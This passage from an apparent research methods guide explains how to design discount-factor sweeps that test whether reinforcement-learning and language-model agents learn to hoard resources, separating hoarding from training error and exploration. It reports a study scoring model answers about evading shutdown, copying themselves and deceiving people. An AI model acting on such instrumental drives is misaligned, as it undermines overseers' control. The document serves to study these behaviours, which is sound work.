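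Matching agents on raw discounted return is worse, because the maximum achievable return depends on γ. In the workshop, a discounted return of 10 is close to the maximum at γ = 0.9, where the best policy earns 10.75, but very poor at γ = 0.99, where the best policy earns about 345. Undiscounted return puts all agents on one scale, but it penalises short-horizon agents for optimising their own objective.

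Normalised regret measures each agent against its own objective:

regret = (optimal value − agent's value) / (optimal value − random policy's value)

All three values use the agent's training discount factor and the same starting states. An optimal policy scores 0 and the random policy scores 1. The planner supplies the optimal value and can calculate the other two exactly because it has a model of the environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the score, and neither does adding a constant to every reward in a task that never ends.

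The experimenter has to specify the random policy. In the earlier workshop, which has jobs for nine machines and space for 100, the random policy could, for example, buy a number of machines drawn uniformly from zero to the remaining space. At an effective horizon of 20 steps, the optimal value is then about 36 and the random policy's value is about −137. At 160 steps, the optimal value is about 432 and the random policy's is about 251. The gap between the two values is similar at both horizons, at 173 and 181 units. As a share of this gap, a surplus machine bought at the start adds slightly more than 1 percentage point of regret at both horizons. If regret were measured as a share of the optimal value instead, the same machine would add 5.6 percentage points at the shorter horizon and 0.5 at the longer one.

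The table gives invented results for two learning algorithms in this workshop. The optimal stock is nine machines throughout, and all regret comes from surplus machines or from buying too late.

| Algorithm | Effective horizon (steps) | Training steps | Normalised regret | Surplus machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 million | 5% | 2 |
| A | 160 | 1 million | 20% | 11 |
| A | 160 | 6 million | 5% | 2 |
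| B | 20 | 1 million | 5% | 0 |
| B | 160 | 1 million | 20% | 11 |
| B | 160 | 6 million | 5% | 4 |

After a million steps, both algorithms seem to produce much more hoarding at the long horizon. When the comparison is made at a regret of 5 per cent instead, the difference disappears for algorithm A, so its extra machines came from incomplete training. Algorithm B still buys four more machines at the long horizon than at the short one. This remaining difference may reflect learned acquisitiveness, and the experimenter can examine it further with the devaluation test.

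### Tuning and matching checkpoints

The experimenter should tune the algorithm separately at each discount factor, trying the same number of settings each time and choosing the one with the lowest regret at the training γ. *Average-DICE* (2025), for example, reports that its method for estimating a policy's performance from existing data needs retuning for each discount factor. The final runs should use fresh random seeds, because the chosen settings may have performed best partly by luck.

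During those runs, the experimenter saves a copy of the policy (a checkpoint) at regular intervals, say every 50,000 steps, and calculates its regret and stock. Plotting stock against regret gives one curve for each run. The main comparison is between the curves at several regret levels chosen in advance, such as 20, 10 and 5 per cent. If long-horizon agents have more excess stock at every level, unequal training is a much less plausible explanation than if they have more only at 20 per cent.

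Regret can rise as well as fall during training, so the plan needs a rule for runs that cross a regret level more than once. One option is to average the stock over all checkpoints within a narrow band around the level. If the environment is too large to calculate regret exactly, the experimenter should choose checkpoints using one set of test episodes and measure their stock on another. Otherwise, a policy that got lucky in the test episodes could be chosen for the comparison, with its stock measurement distorted by the same luck.

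### Evaluating every policy at every discount factor

Scoring each policy at every γ in the sweep, not only the one it trained with, takes little extra work and can reveal training failures. The table shows these scores for three of the original workshop agents, assuming they bought all their machines at the start.

| Training γ | Machines | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.95 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
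|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 10.1 | 34.6 | 230.6 |
| 0.95 | 15 | −0.1 | 33.0 | 298.5 |
| 0.99 | 70 | −96.5 | −48.2 | 338.5 |
| Best possible | – | 10.8 | 35.8 | 345.4 |

When both agents are evaluated at γ = 0.95, the one trained at 0.9 does better than the one trained at 0.95. Training at 0.95 therefore missed a better policy that the same algorithm found with a shorter horizon, much as the results of Amit and colleagues suggest. This comparison doesn't require a planner. In an environment too large to solve, the best policy from any run can stand in for the optimum at each γ, although the regrets will be too low if no run found an optimal policy.

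The experimenter can also find the discount factor at which each policy would be optimal. Owning 6 machines is optimal at effective horizons between 13 and 15 steps, owning 15 between 31 and 33, and owning 70 between 141 and 143. The agents' nominal horizons were 10, 20 and 100 steps, so all three bought roughly as if their horizon were one and a half times the intended length. An error in how the algorithm handles time could produce this pattern without any special tendency to acquire. Giving the agents an unrelated choice between a small reward now and a larger one later would help distinguish these explanations, because a mistaken horizon should affect that choice too.

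### How much stock error alone produces

Even agents with no disposition to acquire will hold the wrong stock if they make mistakes, and the mistakes may not cancel out. In the workshop at γ = 0.99, an agent with 33 machines loses about as much value as the one with 70. If errors of this size were equally common in both directions, the average stock would be 51.5 machines, or 2.5 more than the optimum. The excess arises because value falls faster below the optimum than above it.

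A noisy planner shows how much excess to expect from error in a particular environment:

1. Take the planner's value for each action in each state and add random noise.
2. Let the policy choose the action that now looks best, and calculate its regret.
3. Adjust the amount of noise until the regret matches the trained agent's.
4. Repeat with many draws of the noise and record the stock each time.

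This gives a range of stocks that this kind of error would produce at that level of regret. If a trained agent's stock is well above the range, this kind of error probably doesn't explain it. The experimenter needs a separate range for each discount factor because, as the planner's bound on near-optimal stocks showed, the same regret can allow very different stocks at different horizons.

The answer depends on the kind of noise. Noise redrawn at every step makes the policy switch at random between buying and not buying, which can only add machines in a workshop without resale. A trained network usually makes similar mistakes in similar states. The experimenter can imitate this by drawing the noise once per policy and making it vary smoothly with the stock. It is worth trying several kinds of noise and treating an agent's excess as unexplained only if it exceeds the range for each of them.

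### When matching misleads

Two agents with the same regret may have made opposite mistakes, like the agents with 33 and 70 machines. The direction of the error could also depend on the horizon. Like a planner that stops after too few passes, an undertrained agent at a long horizon could buy too few machines, which could hide a real disposition to buy too many. Matching agents on regret therefore can't replace measuring the signed excess, and it helps to split regret into the parts caused by buying too many machines, buying too few and buying at the wrong time.

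Hoarding itself causes regret. In the nine-job workshop, buying 11 surplus machines at the start adds about 12 percentage points of regret, so an agent that buys that many can never reach 5 per cent, however well it does everything else. Comparing only agents at 5 per cent therefore leaves out the worst hoarders, and may make a real effect of the horizon look smaller or disappear.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by matching agents on skills that don't involve the resource. If the workshop agent also has to assign jobs to machines, the experimenter can combine it with the planner, so that the planner decides how many machines to buy and the trained agent does the rest. The regret of this combined policy measures how well the agent assigns jobs, however many machines it would buy itself. Matching on this regret doesn't directly exclude hoarders, although an agent may still assign jobs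 badly because it trained mostly in a workshop with too many machines.

Discarding runs that never reach the target causes a similar bias. If all ten short-horizon runs reach 5 per cent but only four of the ten long-horizon runs do, those four may differ from the other six in more than training quality. The experimenter should report how many runs reached each level and give the final stock of every run, matched or not. If the horizon effect appears in the full set and disappears after matching, either poor training or a disposition that matching removed could explain the result. Longer training can help separate these explanations, since errors from incomplete training should fade as the remaining runs improve.

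## Separating exploration from hoarding

Matching agents on regret doesn't tell us why they pick things up. Exploration alone can raise the stock that agents hold in a horizon sweep in four ways. Information is worth more to an agent that has longer to use it, agents visit resource-rich states more often in training when episodes are longer, exploration bonuses reward wide coverage, and leftover randomness at test time leads agents to pick things up by chance.

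### The value of finding out

Suppose an agent can either work a familiar seam, which yields 0.7 units of ore per step, or open a crate of an unfamiliar kind, which holds 1 unit or nothing. All crates of one kind have the same chance of holding a unit, and at first the agent considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. A crate is therefore worth 0.5 units on average, less than the seam yields. But the agent can keep opening crates if they turn out to be good and go back to the seam if they don't.

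The Gittins index puts a number on this advantage. It is the sure payment per step, λ, that would make an agent indifferent between taking the payment for ever and trying the uncertain option, with the right to switch to the payment at any time. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, computes it with a small planner whose state is the agent's belief. For a crate, the belief consists of a count of successes, Σ, and a count of observations, n. The planner solves

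V(Σ, n) = max{ 0, Σ/n − λ + γ[ (Σ/n) V(Σ+1, n+1) + (1 − Σ/n) V(Σ, n+1) ] }

where V is the gain over simply taking the payment. The index is the smallest λ at which V is zero. An agent that considers every chance equally likely starts with Σ = 1 and n = 2.

For this starting belief, a table in *Gittens Index* (2019) gives an index of 0.62 at γ = 0.75, and *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) gives 0.87 at γ = 0.99. The opportunity to learn therefore adds 0.12 to the crate's average value at the shorter horizon and 0.37 at the longer one. With a seam that yields 0.7, an optimal agent opens no crates at γ = 0.75 and starts opening them at γ = 0.99.

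With many unfamiliar kinds, the far-sighted agent may open quite a few crates. Half of all new kinds fail on the first try, and one failure lowers a kind's index enough that the agent moves on to a new kind. If opened crates stay in its store, the stock rises with the horizon even though the agent does not value crates in themselves.

This pattern is general. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014) reports Kelly's result that the index never falls as the discount factor γ rises. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (Russo, 2019) gives an intuitive account for normally distributed payoffs. As γ approaches 1, the index approaches the γ-quantile of the agent's belief about the option's average payoff. At γ = 0.99, the agent sees only a 1 per cent chance that the true average exceeds this quantile. A patient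 agent thus treats an unfamiliar option as about as good as it could plausibly be.

### Coverage, bonuses and leftover randomness

The other three effects can occur even when the agent has nothing left to find out. The workshop agent that buys at random on 2 per cent of its steps gathers about 20 machines in 1,000 steps, but it reaches five machines in only about 0.3 per cent of 50-step episodes. An agent trained on long episodes therefore gets plenty of practice at owning ten machines, while one trained on short episodes gets almost none. Changing only the discount factor doesn't fully prevent this difference in practice, because agents that start buying more machines also see larger stocks.

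Exploration bonuses change the objective. A novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited, and early in training these states include every one with a large stock. Some algorithms, such as SAC, reward entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. With n equally likely actions, the entropy is the natural logarithm of n.

Suppose the bonus is 0.1 times the entropy, and buying a toolbox raises the number of harmless actions from two to four. The toolbox increases the bonus by about 0.07 on every later step, for a discounted total of 0.6 units at γ = 0.9 and 6.9 at γ = 0.99. If it costs 2 units, an agent should buy it at the longer horizon but not at the shorter one, even though the tools bring in no other reward. PPO usually applies its entropy term only to the current state, so it doesn't create this incentive to reach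 states with more actions.

Random choices at test time can also produce a horizon effect. In the original workshop, buying the first surplus machine loses 0.2 units at γ = 0.9 but only 0.02 at γ = 0.99, and many policies make large mistakes less often than small ones. For example, a policy might buy with probability 1/(1 + exp(loss/0.1)), which is 12 per cent for the first surplus machine at γ = 0.9 and 45 per cent at γ = 0.99. Starting from the optimal number of machines, it would add one or two in 200 steps at the shorter horizon and about a dozen at the longer one. If the same policy always took the better action, it would add none at either horizon.

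### The horizon task

Psychologists have a similar problem when they study curiosity in people. Someone who picks the less familiar of two options may want to learn about it or may be choosing erratically. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) used an experiment, the horizon task, to separate these explanations in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*. Geana (2015) describes the task in detail in *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration*.

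Thirty-one students each played 320 short games with two slot machines. Each machine gave between 1 and 100 points per play, varying around an average that was fixed within each game but unknown to the player. The experimenters dictated the first four plays. In some games the player had to try each machine twice, and in others one machine once and the other three times. The player then had either one free choice or six, and knew in advance how many.

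Information from the first free choice is useful only if there are more choices to come. Choosing the less familiar machine more often when six choices remain is therefore evidence of information seeking, or "directed exploration". In games with equal information, players gain nothing by favouring either machine for its novelty, so choosing the machine with the lower average more often when six choices remain is evidence of "random exploration".

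The analysis uses only the first free choice because players soon start to favour the better machine and so learn more about it (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017, *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*). Choosing the unfamiliar machine is then hard to tell apart from choosing the worse one.

Leaving out a term for favouring the left or right side, the model for games with unequal information is

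P(less familiar machine) = 1/(1 + exp(−(D + A)/σ))

where D is that machine's average payout so far minus the other's, A is an information bonus in points, and σ is the amount of noise in the decision. With six choices left, players chose the less familiar machine half the time even when its average was 8 points lower, which implies a bonus of about 8. The bonus was larger in the long games for 25 of the 30 players analysed, and the noise was larger for 28.

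Geana also fitted the model to the choices of an optimal player. The optimal player's bonus rose with the horizon too, but it was smaller than the players' bonus, and the optimal player had no noise. So the task warranted part of the rise in information seeking and the rest was excess, much like the stock in a sweep.

Later studies give some reason to treat the two kinds of exploration separately. When Zajkowski and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to inhibit an area at the front of the brain, the information bonus in long games fell by about 5 points, but the noise didn't detectably change. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, found that, among 82 people, those who discounted delayed money more steeply increased their information seeking less from short to long games.

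The correlation behind that result came mainly from the short games, so it does not clearly support a simple link between patience and curiosity. Steep discounters were more willing to choose the uncertain machine when only one choice remained and information had no use. Experimenters running a horizon sweep should report the behaviour of both long-horizon and short-horizon agents, because the difference alone can mislead in the same way.

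### Items that inform and items that last

The same logic works for resources if the experimenter varies separately whether an item teaches the agent anything and whether the agent can keep it. In a mining version, each episode offers one of four kinds of item for 2 units apiece:

- A survey tells the agent which of two sites is richer and then disappears.
- A brick stays in the store but teaches nothing.
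- A map identifies the richer site and stays in the store.
- A token teaches nothing and disappears.

Suppose that knowing which site is richer raises the agent's income by 0.2 per step on average. The information is worth 1.8 units at γ = 0.9, 3.8 at γ = 0.95 and 19.8 at γ = 0.99. An optimal agent buys no survey at γ = 0.9. It buys exactly one at γ = 0.95 and at γ = 0.99, because a second survey would add no information.

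Bricks need to be useful in some training episodes so that the agent can develop a habit of collecting them. Tokens should be equally worthwhile in training but give their reward immediately. In the test, as in the earlier persistence tests, a signal familiar from training shows that bricks and tokens are now worthless. The table shows how each cause, acting alone, should change purchases as the horizon grows.

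| Item | Agent seeks information | Agent hoards | Agent chooses more randomly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | More | No change | More |
| Brick | No change | More | More |
| Map | More | More | More |
| Token | No change | No change | More |

The comparison between bricks and tokens is the most useful for measuring hoarding. Suppose short-horizon agents buy worthless bricks in 13 per cent of episodes and worthless tokens in 10 per cent, while long-horizon agents buy bricks in 30 per cent and tokens in 12 per cent. The preference for things that last grows from 3 to 18 percentage points. Seeking information can't explain this growth because agents learn nothing from either item, and random buying should affect both about equally.

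As in the horizon task, the experimenter should set the agent's knowledge and initial stock independently and analyse its first free purchase separately, because later in an episode, agents that have bought more maps will also know more. The experimenter should also begin some episodes by telling the agent which site is richer. An agent that wanted the information should then stop buying surveys and maps, while one that wanted to own a map may still buy it.

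### Controls in training and testing

The item design identifies what kind of behaviour an agent has learned. Changes to training can show where that behaviour came from, because each change removes a different effect of exploration.

| Control | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent observes the full state of an environment whose rules never change | Any reason for the trained agent to gather information | Gaps in its training experience |
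| Episodes start from every possible state, with the same mix at each horizon | Differences in the starting stocks that agents practise with | Differences in where their policies take them next |
| Every agent learns from the same fixed dataset | All differences in experience | Errors in situations the dataset rarely covers |
| Training continues after bonuses and entropy terms are off | The continuing reward for wide coverage | Habits that the extra training hasn't undone |
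| The frozen policy always takes its most probable action | Random purchases in the test | Habits that came from random purchases in training |

The first control requires the environment to be the same in every episode. If the price of ore changes between episodes and the agent can't see the price, it still has a reason to investigate. The agent also has to discover the rules during training, so this control removes the value of information only for the trained policy.

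The fixed dataset is the most thorough control because the agents don't explore. Each record contains a state, an action, the resulting reward and the next state, none of which depends on the learner's discount factor, γ. The experimenter can therefore collect the data once and recalculate the learning targets for each agent's γ. The nine-job workshop with space for 100 machines has only about 200 combinations of stock and action, so 200,000 records would provide around 1,000 examples of each.

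Even with a fixed dataset, learning is harder at some horizons than at others. Hu and colleagues prove that lowering the discount factor is equivalent to a form of pessimism. The optimal policy at γ = 0.9 is also optimal for an agent with γ = 0.99 that expects a 9 per cent chance, on every step, of landing in the worst possible state. This pessimism can keep short-horizon agents from overvaluing situations that are rare in the data. If large stocks are rare, long-horizon agents may overvalue them and appear to hoard, even though all the agents learned from the same data. The dataset therefore needs good coverage of both large and small stocks.

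Turning off an exploration bonus only for the test has no effect on a frozen policy, because the policy has already learned from the bonus and rewards no longer update it. The experimenter has to remove the bonus during training and continue training until the agent's regret and stock stop changing. Removing the bonus in several stages and saving copies of the policy along the way shows how much of the stock disappears with the bonus.

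Always taking the most probable action can trap a policy in a corner that it would otherwise have left through an occasional random move. It is therefore best to test each policy both with and without sampling from its action probabilities. If the excess appears only with sampling, randomness at test time is the likely cause.

### How coverage changes a learned policy

The random-reset experiments by Wan and colleagues show how much the range of states an agent visits can matter. Resets helped the humanoid robot by exposing it to more of the environment, but they helped a swimming robot, which had wandered too far, by keeping it closer to its starting position.

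In one run without resets, the angle of the swimmer's front segment drifted from 0 to −50 radians, about eight full turns, in the first million steps. The angle had no limit, so the agent kept encountering values it had never seen, and it failed to learn to swim effectively. With a 0.1 per cent chance of a reset on each step, it learned to undulate forward like a snake.

Random resets also alter the task slightly, so Wan and colleagues ran a cleaner test that kept the original task without resets but converted every angle to its equivalent between −π and π. This didn't change how the robot moved or what earned reward. Yet performance relative to a random policy improved by 347 per cent for TD3, 1,027 per cent for SAC and 1,608 per cent for DDPG. A narrower range of inputs produced a very different policy with the same rewards and discount factor.

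An uncapped resource stock could cause the same problem as the swimmer's angle. When long-horizon agents gather more, the network receives stock levels that were absent from its training and may behave arbitrarily. A cap and a wide range of starting stocks would prevent this. The experimenter can also run the sweep with and without varied starting stocks. If the horizon effect disappears when all agents train on all stock levels, uneven coverage of those levels in training probably caused it.

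### Agents rewarded for having options

Some exploration methods directly reward an agent for being able to do many things. Empowerment, the best-known measure of this kind, is the amount of information an agent's choice of behaviour can convey about what happens later. An agent that can reliably bring about eight distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of three bits. Unlike POWER, empowerment needs no reward functions.

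Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents to maximise empowerment in a fast version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The agents received no reward from the game, but they gathered wood and saplings, made tools, avoided enemies and built simple shelters. After a billion training steps, they typically completed seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without external reward. Agents rewarded only for surviving did not learn the more complex crafting.

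This is good evidence that resource gathering can emerge from a reward for having options. However, Ji and colleagues defined empowerment in this game as control over the agent's inventory, partly because an agent rewarded for control over its own health might learn to harm itself as a way of exercising that control. The agent gathers materials because they increase the range of inventories it can produce, so its gathering is close to what it was trained to do.

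The definition made a large difference in another of their tasks, in which a four-legged robot shares an arena with a ball. The robot walked to the centre of the arena when empowerment covered every part of the robot and the ball, but went to the ball when empowerment covered only the ball's position.

A sweep using this bonus couldn't credit a rise in gathering to a longer horizon, because the discount factor appears in the objective twice. The agent maximises the discounted sum of its empowerment at each step:

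E(s₀) + γE(s₁) + γ²E(s₂) + …

But E also depends on γ. It measures the agent's influence on a state a random number of steps ahead, with an average of 1/(1−γ). Suppose a tool takes 30 steps to make. At γ = 0.9, only about 5 per cent of the sampled states are at least that far ahead, while at γ = 0.99 about 75 per cent are. Raising γ therefore makes the agent more patient and also changes its reward function so that slow crafting projects count for much more.

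An experimenter could separate the two effects by fixing the γ inside the empowerment measure and varying only the γ in the sum. The planner's baseline would then have to include the bonus, since gathering that looks excessive under the game's own reward may be optimal once the bonus is added. Leaving the bonus out is simpler if the question is about an ordinary task reward.

### When an agent never stops being uncertain

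All these controls assume that exploration eventually ends, which is reasonable when the options' payoffs never change. Chakravorty and Mahajan note that an agent that explores optimally by following the Gittins index eventually settles on one option permanently, and may settle on the wrong one.

If the world keeps changing, it can be optimal to keep gathering information indefinitely. Suppose the richer site in the mining example has a 2 per cent chance of running out on each step, after which the agent's income returns to normal until it pays for another survey. A survey is then worth about 1.5 units at γ = 0.9, 2.7 at γ = 0.95 and 6.5 at γ = 0.99. Each survey costs 2 units, so an optimal agent never buys one at γ = 0.9, the shortest horizon. At the two longer horizons, it buys a new one whenever a site runs out, which is about 20 times in 1,000 steps.

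A planner that always knows where the rich site is would buy no surveys, so an experimenter who used it as the baseline would count all 20 of the rational agent's surveys as excess. This apparent excess would rise from 0 to 20 as the horizon lengthened. If each survey left a map that the agent couldn't discard, the perfectly rational agent would also have a growing hoard of maps.

The right baseline is a planner that also accounts for its own uncertainty. Its state combines the physical situation with a belief about everything the agent can't observe, and its model includes how each action might change that belief. In a sweep, the natural starting belief is the distribution from which the experimenter draws the training environments, because a trained agent has had the chance to learn it.

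Beliefs multiply the number of states just as extra features do, so five uncertain options with 20 possible beliefs each produce 3.2 million combinations, before counting levels of the stock. The Gittins index avoids this growth by evaluating each option separately, but only if options don't change while unused and the reward depends only on the option in use. A shared stock of resources violates the second condition, and sites that run dry on their own can violate the first. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) reports that the index also isn't exactly optimal in episodes of fixed length, although it behaved almost identically to the optimal strategy in small examples with two options.

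As with value iteration, stopping too early causes the largest errors at long horizons. When Edwards stopped the calculation for the unfamiliar crate after 20 steps, the index was too low by 0.008 at γ = 0.9 and by 0.037 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, the error was still 0.018 after 100 steps, and it took 400 steps to bring it below 0.001. A baseline with this error would undervalue information and make sensible curiosity look like hoarding.

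Some theorists doubt that curiosity can be separated from the pursuit of power. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that plans by considering every computable hypothesis about its world. They argue that such an agent would seek control partly to reduce its uncertainty, even when control brings no immediate gain in reward.

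Their argument is purely theoretical, and one step looks weak. They show that a learning agent's estimate of its empowerment becomes exact as its policy approaches AIXI's, and conclude that the agent maximises empowerment. But an agent can estimate its empowerment perfectly without moving to states where it has more. If their conclusion is still correct, a planner with the correct beliefs would seek the same control for the same reasons, and the experimenter would count that behaviour as optimal. Only gathering beyond what this planner does could then be learned acquisitiveness.

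## Sweeps with language-model agents

The agents discussed so far start training with no habits and act in steps of a fixed size. A language-model agent, by contrast, has already learned from human text how people save and invest. It also acts in turns, each of which may contain thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) and often ends with a call to a tool such as a web browser.

### Four ways to set the horizon

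| Control | Effect on the training objective |
|---|---|
| Discount factor for each turn | Later rewards count for less |
| Cap on the number of turns | Rewards after the cap disappear |
| Timing of the reward | Determines which choices discounting can affect |
| Horizon stated in the prompt | None, unless the reward changes to match |

The timing of rewards matters because most agent tasks give only one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how language-model training assigns credit, describes tasks of 10 to more than 100 turns with a single reward at the end. Suppose a language model runs the workshop for exactly 50 turns. If it receives its profit after every turn, the optimal purchase is 4 machines at γ = 0.9 and 19 at γ = 0.99. If the environment pays the total profit on the last turn, the optimal purchase is 24 machines at every discount factor above zero, because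 discounting shrinks every policy's reward by the same proportion.

A sweep over γ could still produce a slope there. Some algorithms discount the final reward back to each turn, so at γ = 0.95 the first turn's update has only about 8 per cent of the last turn's weight. The agent should buy its machines on the first turn, so short-horizon agents would learn that decision more slowly, and the sweep would measure this difference in learning speed.

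*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that discounting a single final reward penalizes longer episodes when the agent can finish early. Gathering uses up turns, so agents trained at a lower γ may gather less only because their training favored shorter episodes.

The experimenter must also decide what counts as a step. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which introduces training environments for language-model agents, distinguishes three options: a single token, a whole response, or the whole interaction. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, or roughly 2,000 tokens per turn. With γ = 0.99, a reward one turn away keeps 99 per cent of its value if each turn is a step, but only about a billionth if each token is a step.

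### Discounting by turn

The most common training method for these agents is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's total reward with the group's average. It then makes every action more likely in the better attempts and less likely in the worse ones. In multi-turn tasks, GRPO treats the whole interaction as one action, so there is no later action to discount and γ is effectively fixed at 1.

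Liu and colleagues instead treated each response as an action and used a version of REINFORCE that can discount by turn. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, to guess a hidden number from 1 to 50. After each guess, the agent learns whether the number is higher or lower, so the best strategy is binary search. Lowering γ reduced the number of turns towards about 5.6, the base-2 logarithm of 50, which Liu and colleagues treat as the optimum.

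The exact target is lower because binary search sometimes finds the number early. It takes at most six guesses and averages 4.86. If only a correct guess earned reward, binary search would be the best strategy at every γ between 0 and 1. A gradual change in the number of turns as γ varied would then show how strongly training pushed agents towards that same strategy. Agents have nothing to store in this game, so it shows that turn-level discounting can change behaviour but not that it changes accumulation.

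Some newer group-based methods do discount individual turns. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that choosing the right γ is crucial to its method's final performance. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares γ = 0.95 with γ = 1 on AppWorld, where agents carry out errands across simulated phone and computer apps. The comparison uses three sizes of Qwen3.5, with three training runs at each setting.

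| Model size (parameters) | Tasks completed at γ = 0.95 | Tasks completed at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

With discounting, attempts by the two smaller models were 9 and 20 per cent shorter than under ordinary GRPO, and the lost successes were mostly on medium and hard tasks. Ma and colleagues call this effect a "length tax". It may reflect a sensible trade-off rather than poor learning, since at γ = 0.95 a 70 per cent chance of success after 10 turns is worth more than certain success after 20 (0.42 against 0.36). To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to score each agent at its own γ. This method also discounts only part of the learning signal, because it still compares whole attempts by their undiscounted totals.

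It is simpler to have the environment discount the rewards and return their total as the single reward for the attempt. GRPO then trains on the discounted objective even though its own γ is still 1. But every turn gets the same credit. When Liu and colleagues tested games with a reward on every turn, GRPO learned less well than methods that credit each turn separately.

### Caps on turns

Researchers who use GRPO usually tune the turn cap instead. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested training caps of 5, 10 and 20 turns on an agent built on Gemma 3 12B, another open model. The agent worked on WebArena, a collection of tasks on simulated websites. After each round, they trained the model to imitate only its successful attempts. All the agents could use up to 30 turns in testing, although most tasks need only about six.

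The agent with a cap of 5 learned quickly, but its performance fell with further training, and it often stopped too early in tests. Agents with longer caps learned more slowly and had more random policies. At first, the agent with a cap of 20 tended to associate actions such as going back or trying random links with success, because they appeared in attempts that eventually succeeded. It began to recover after several rounds. The longer cap helped on complex sites that required exploration but made little difference on simpler ones.

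The cap therefore changed the training data as well as the objective. A cap of 5 removes every success that takes more than five turns, which leaves fewer and shorter examples to imitate. Monster Gridworld had a similar problem, where short episodes gave agents little experience of a board without monsters.

On WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real websites, the untrained model completed 55.8 per cent of tasks. Training with a fixed cap of 10 raised this to 59.1 per cent, but training with a fixed cap of 30 lowered it to 45.2 per cent as the agent began to explore aimlessly. If the websites had contained items to collect, this agent might well have collected more of them, and a sweep over caps would have shown a horizon effect.

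Testing every trained agent at every turn cap is a useful check. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a similar approach, varying both the number of attempts and the number of turns allowed in each. For example, one agent might be trained with 20 turns and another with 5. If the first gathers more than the second only in a 20-turn test, the extra time may explain the difference. If it also gathers more in a 5-turn test, training has changed how it uses the same amount of time.

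### Schedules that lengthen the horizon

Because long caps make early training inefficient, some researchers raise the cap during training. Shen, Bai and colleagues tried two schedules, both with an upper limit of 30 turns. One started at about 10 turns and added one each round, and the other used caps of 10, 20 and then 30. After ten rounds, the gradual schedule reached 29.5 per cent success on their WebArena test tasks and the faster one 32.25 per cent. But the gradual schedule was still capped at about 20 turns by then, while the faster one had spent most of its training at 30. On WebVoyager, the faster schedule reached 64.8 per cent, well above the rate with either fixed cap.

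*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar schedule for a research agent that searches the web and inspects images, eventually allowing it 75 turns. An agent with a fixed cap of 75 turns did no better early on than one with a cap of 25, and its scores later fell.

Schedules that raise the horizon cap during training can't serve as a horizon sweep, though they may be a sensible way to train a capable agent. If an experimenter saves one checkpoint at each cap, the checkpoint with the longest horizon has also had the most training. Other settings may have changed too, as in *Long-MDR*, where a stronger model guided only the early training.

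Branching the run separates the two effects. When the cap is due to rise from 10 to 20 turns, the experimenter copies the model, its optimiser state and its settings. The experimenter keeps one copy at 10 turns, moves the other to 20, and trains both copies for the same number of updates. Any difference between them comes from the new cap, including its effect on the training data. The experimenter should still match the copies on regret.

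### Why one checkpoint can mislead

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) illustrates how much the amount of training can matter. It reports tests of 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with published checkpoints, on InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts about behaviour such as evading shutdown, making copies of itself and deceiving people. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning. The "instrumental rate" is the share of answers that scored at least 0.5.

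| Stage of training | Instrumental rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 100 | 36.8% | 26–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The rate rose from 25.0 per cent to 46.1 per cent near step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 per cent. More than half of that rise came before reinforcement learning began, in the stage that trained the model on preferred and rejected answers. The peak is also uncertain, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of answers at step 200, compared with 88 per cent for the final model. The later decline is better supported, because the rate fell at every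 tested checkpoint after step 275.

Alparslan and colleagues did not vary the horizon, and they measured what a model writes, not what it acquires. But if agents in a sweep followed a similar curve, the conclusion could reverse depending on when they were compared. Suppose two agents follow the original model's curve exactly, but the long-horizon agent learns half as fast. At step 200, the short-horizon agent has a rate of 46.1 per cent and the long-horizon agent has 36.8 per cent, the original model's rate at step 100, so a longer horizon seems to reduce instrumental behaviour. At step 800, the short-horizon agent has a rate of 22.4 per cent and the long-horizon agent has about 36 per cent, so a longer horizon seems to increase it.

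In this example, the horizon affects only how fast the agents learn. Plotting each agent's whole path would show this, and comparing the agents at equal regret would largely remove the difference between them.

### When the prompt states the horizon

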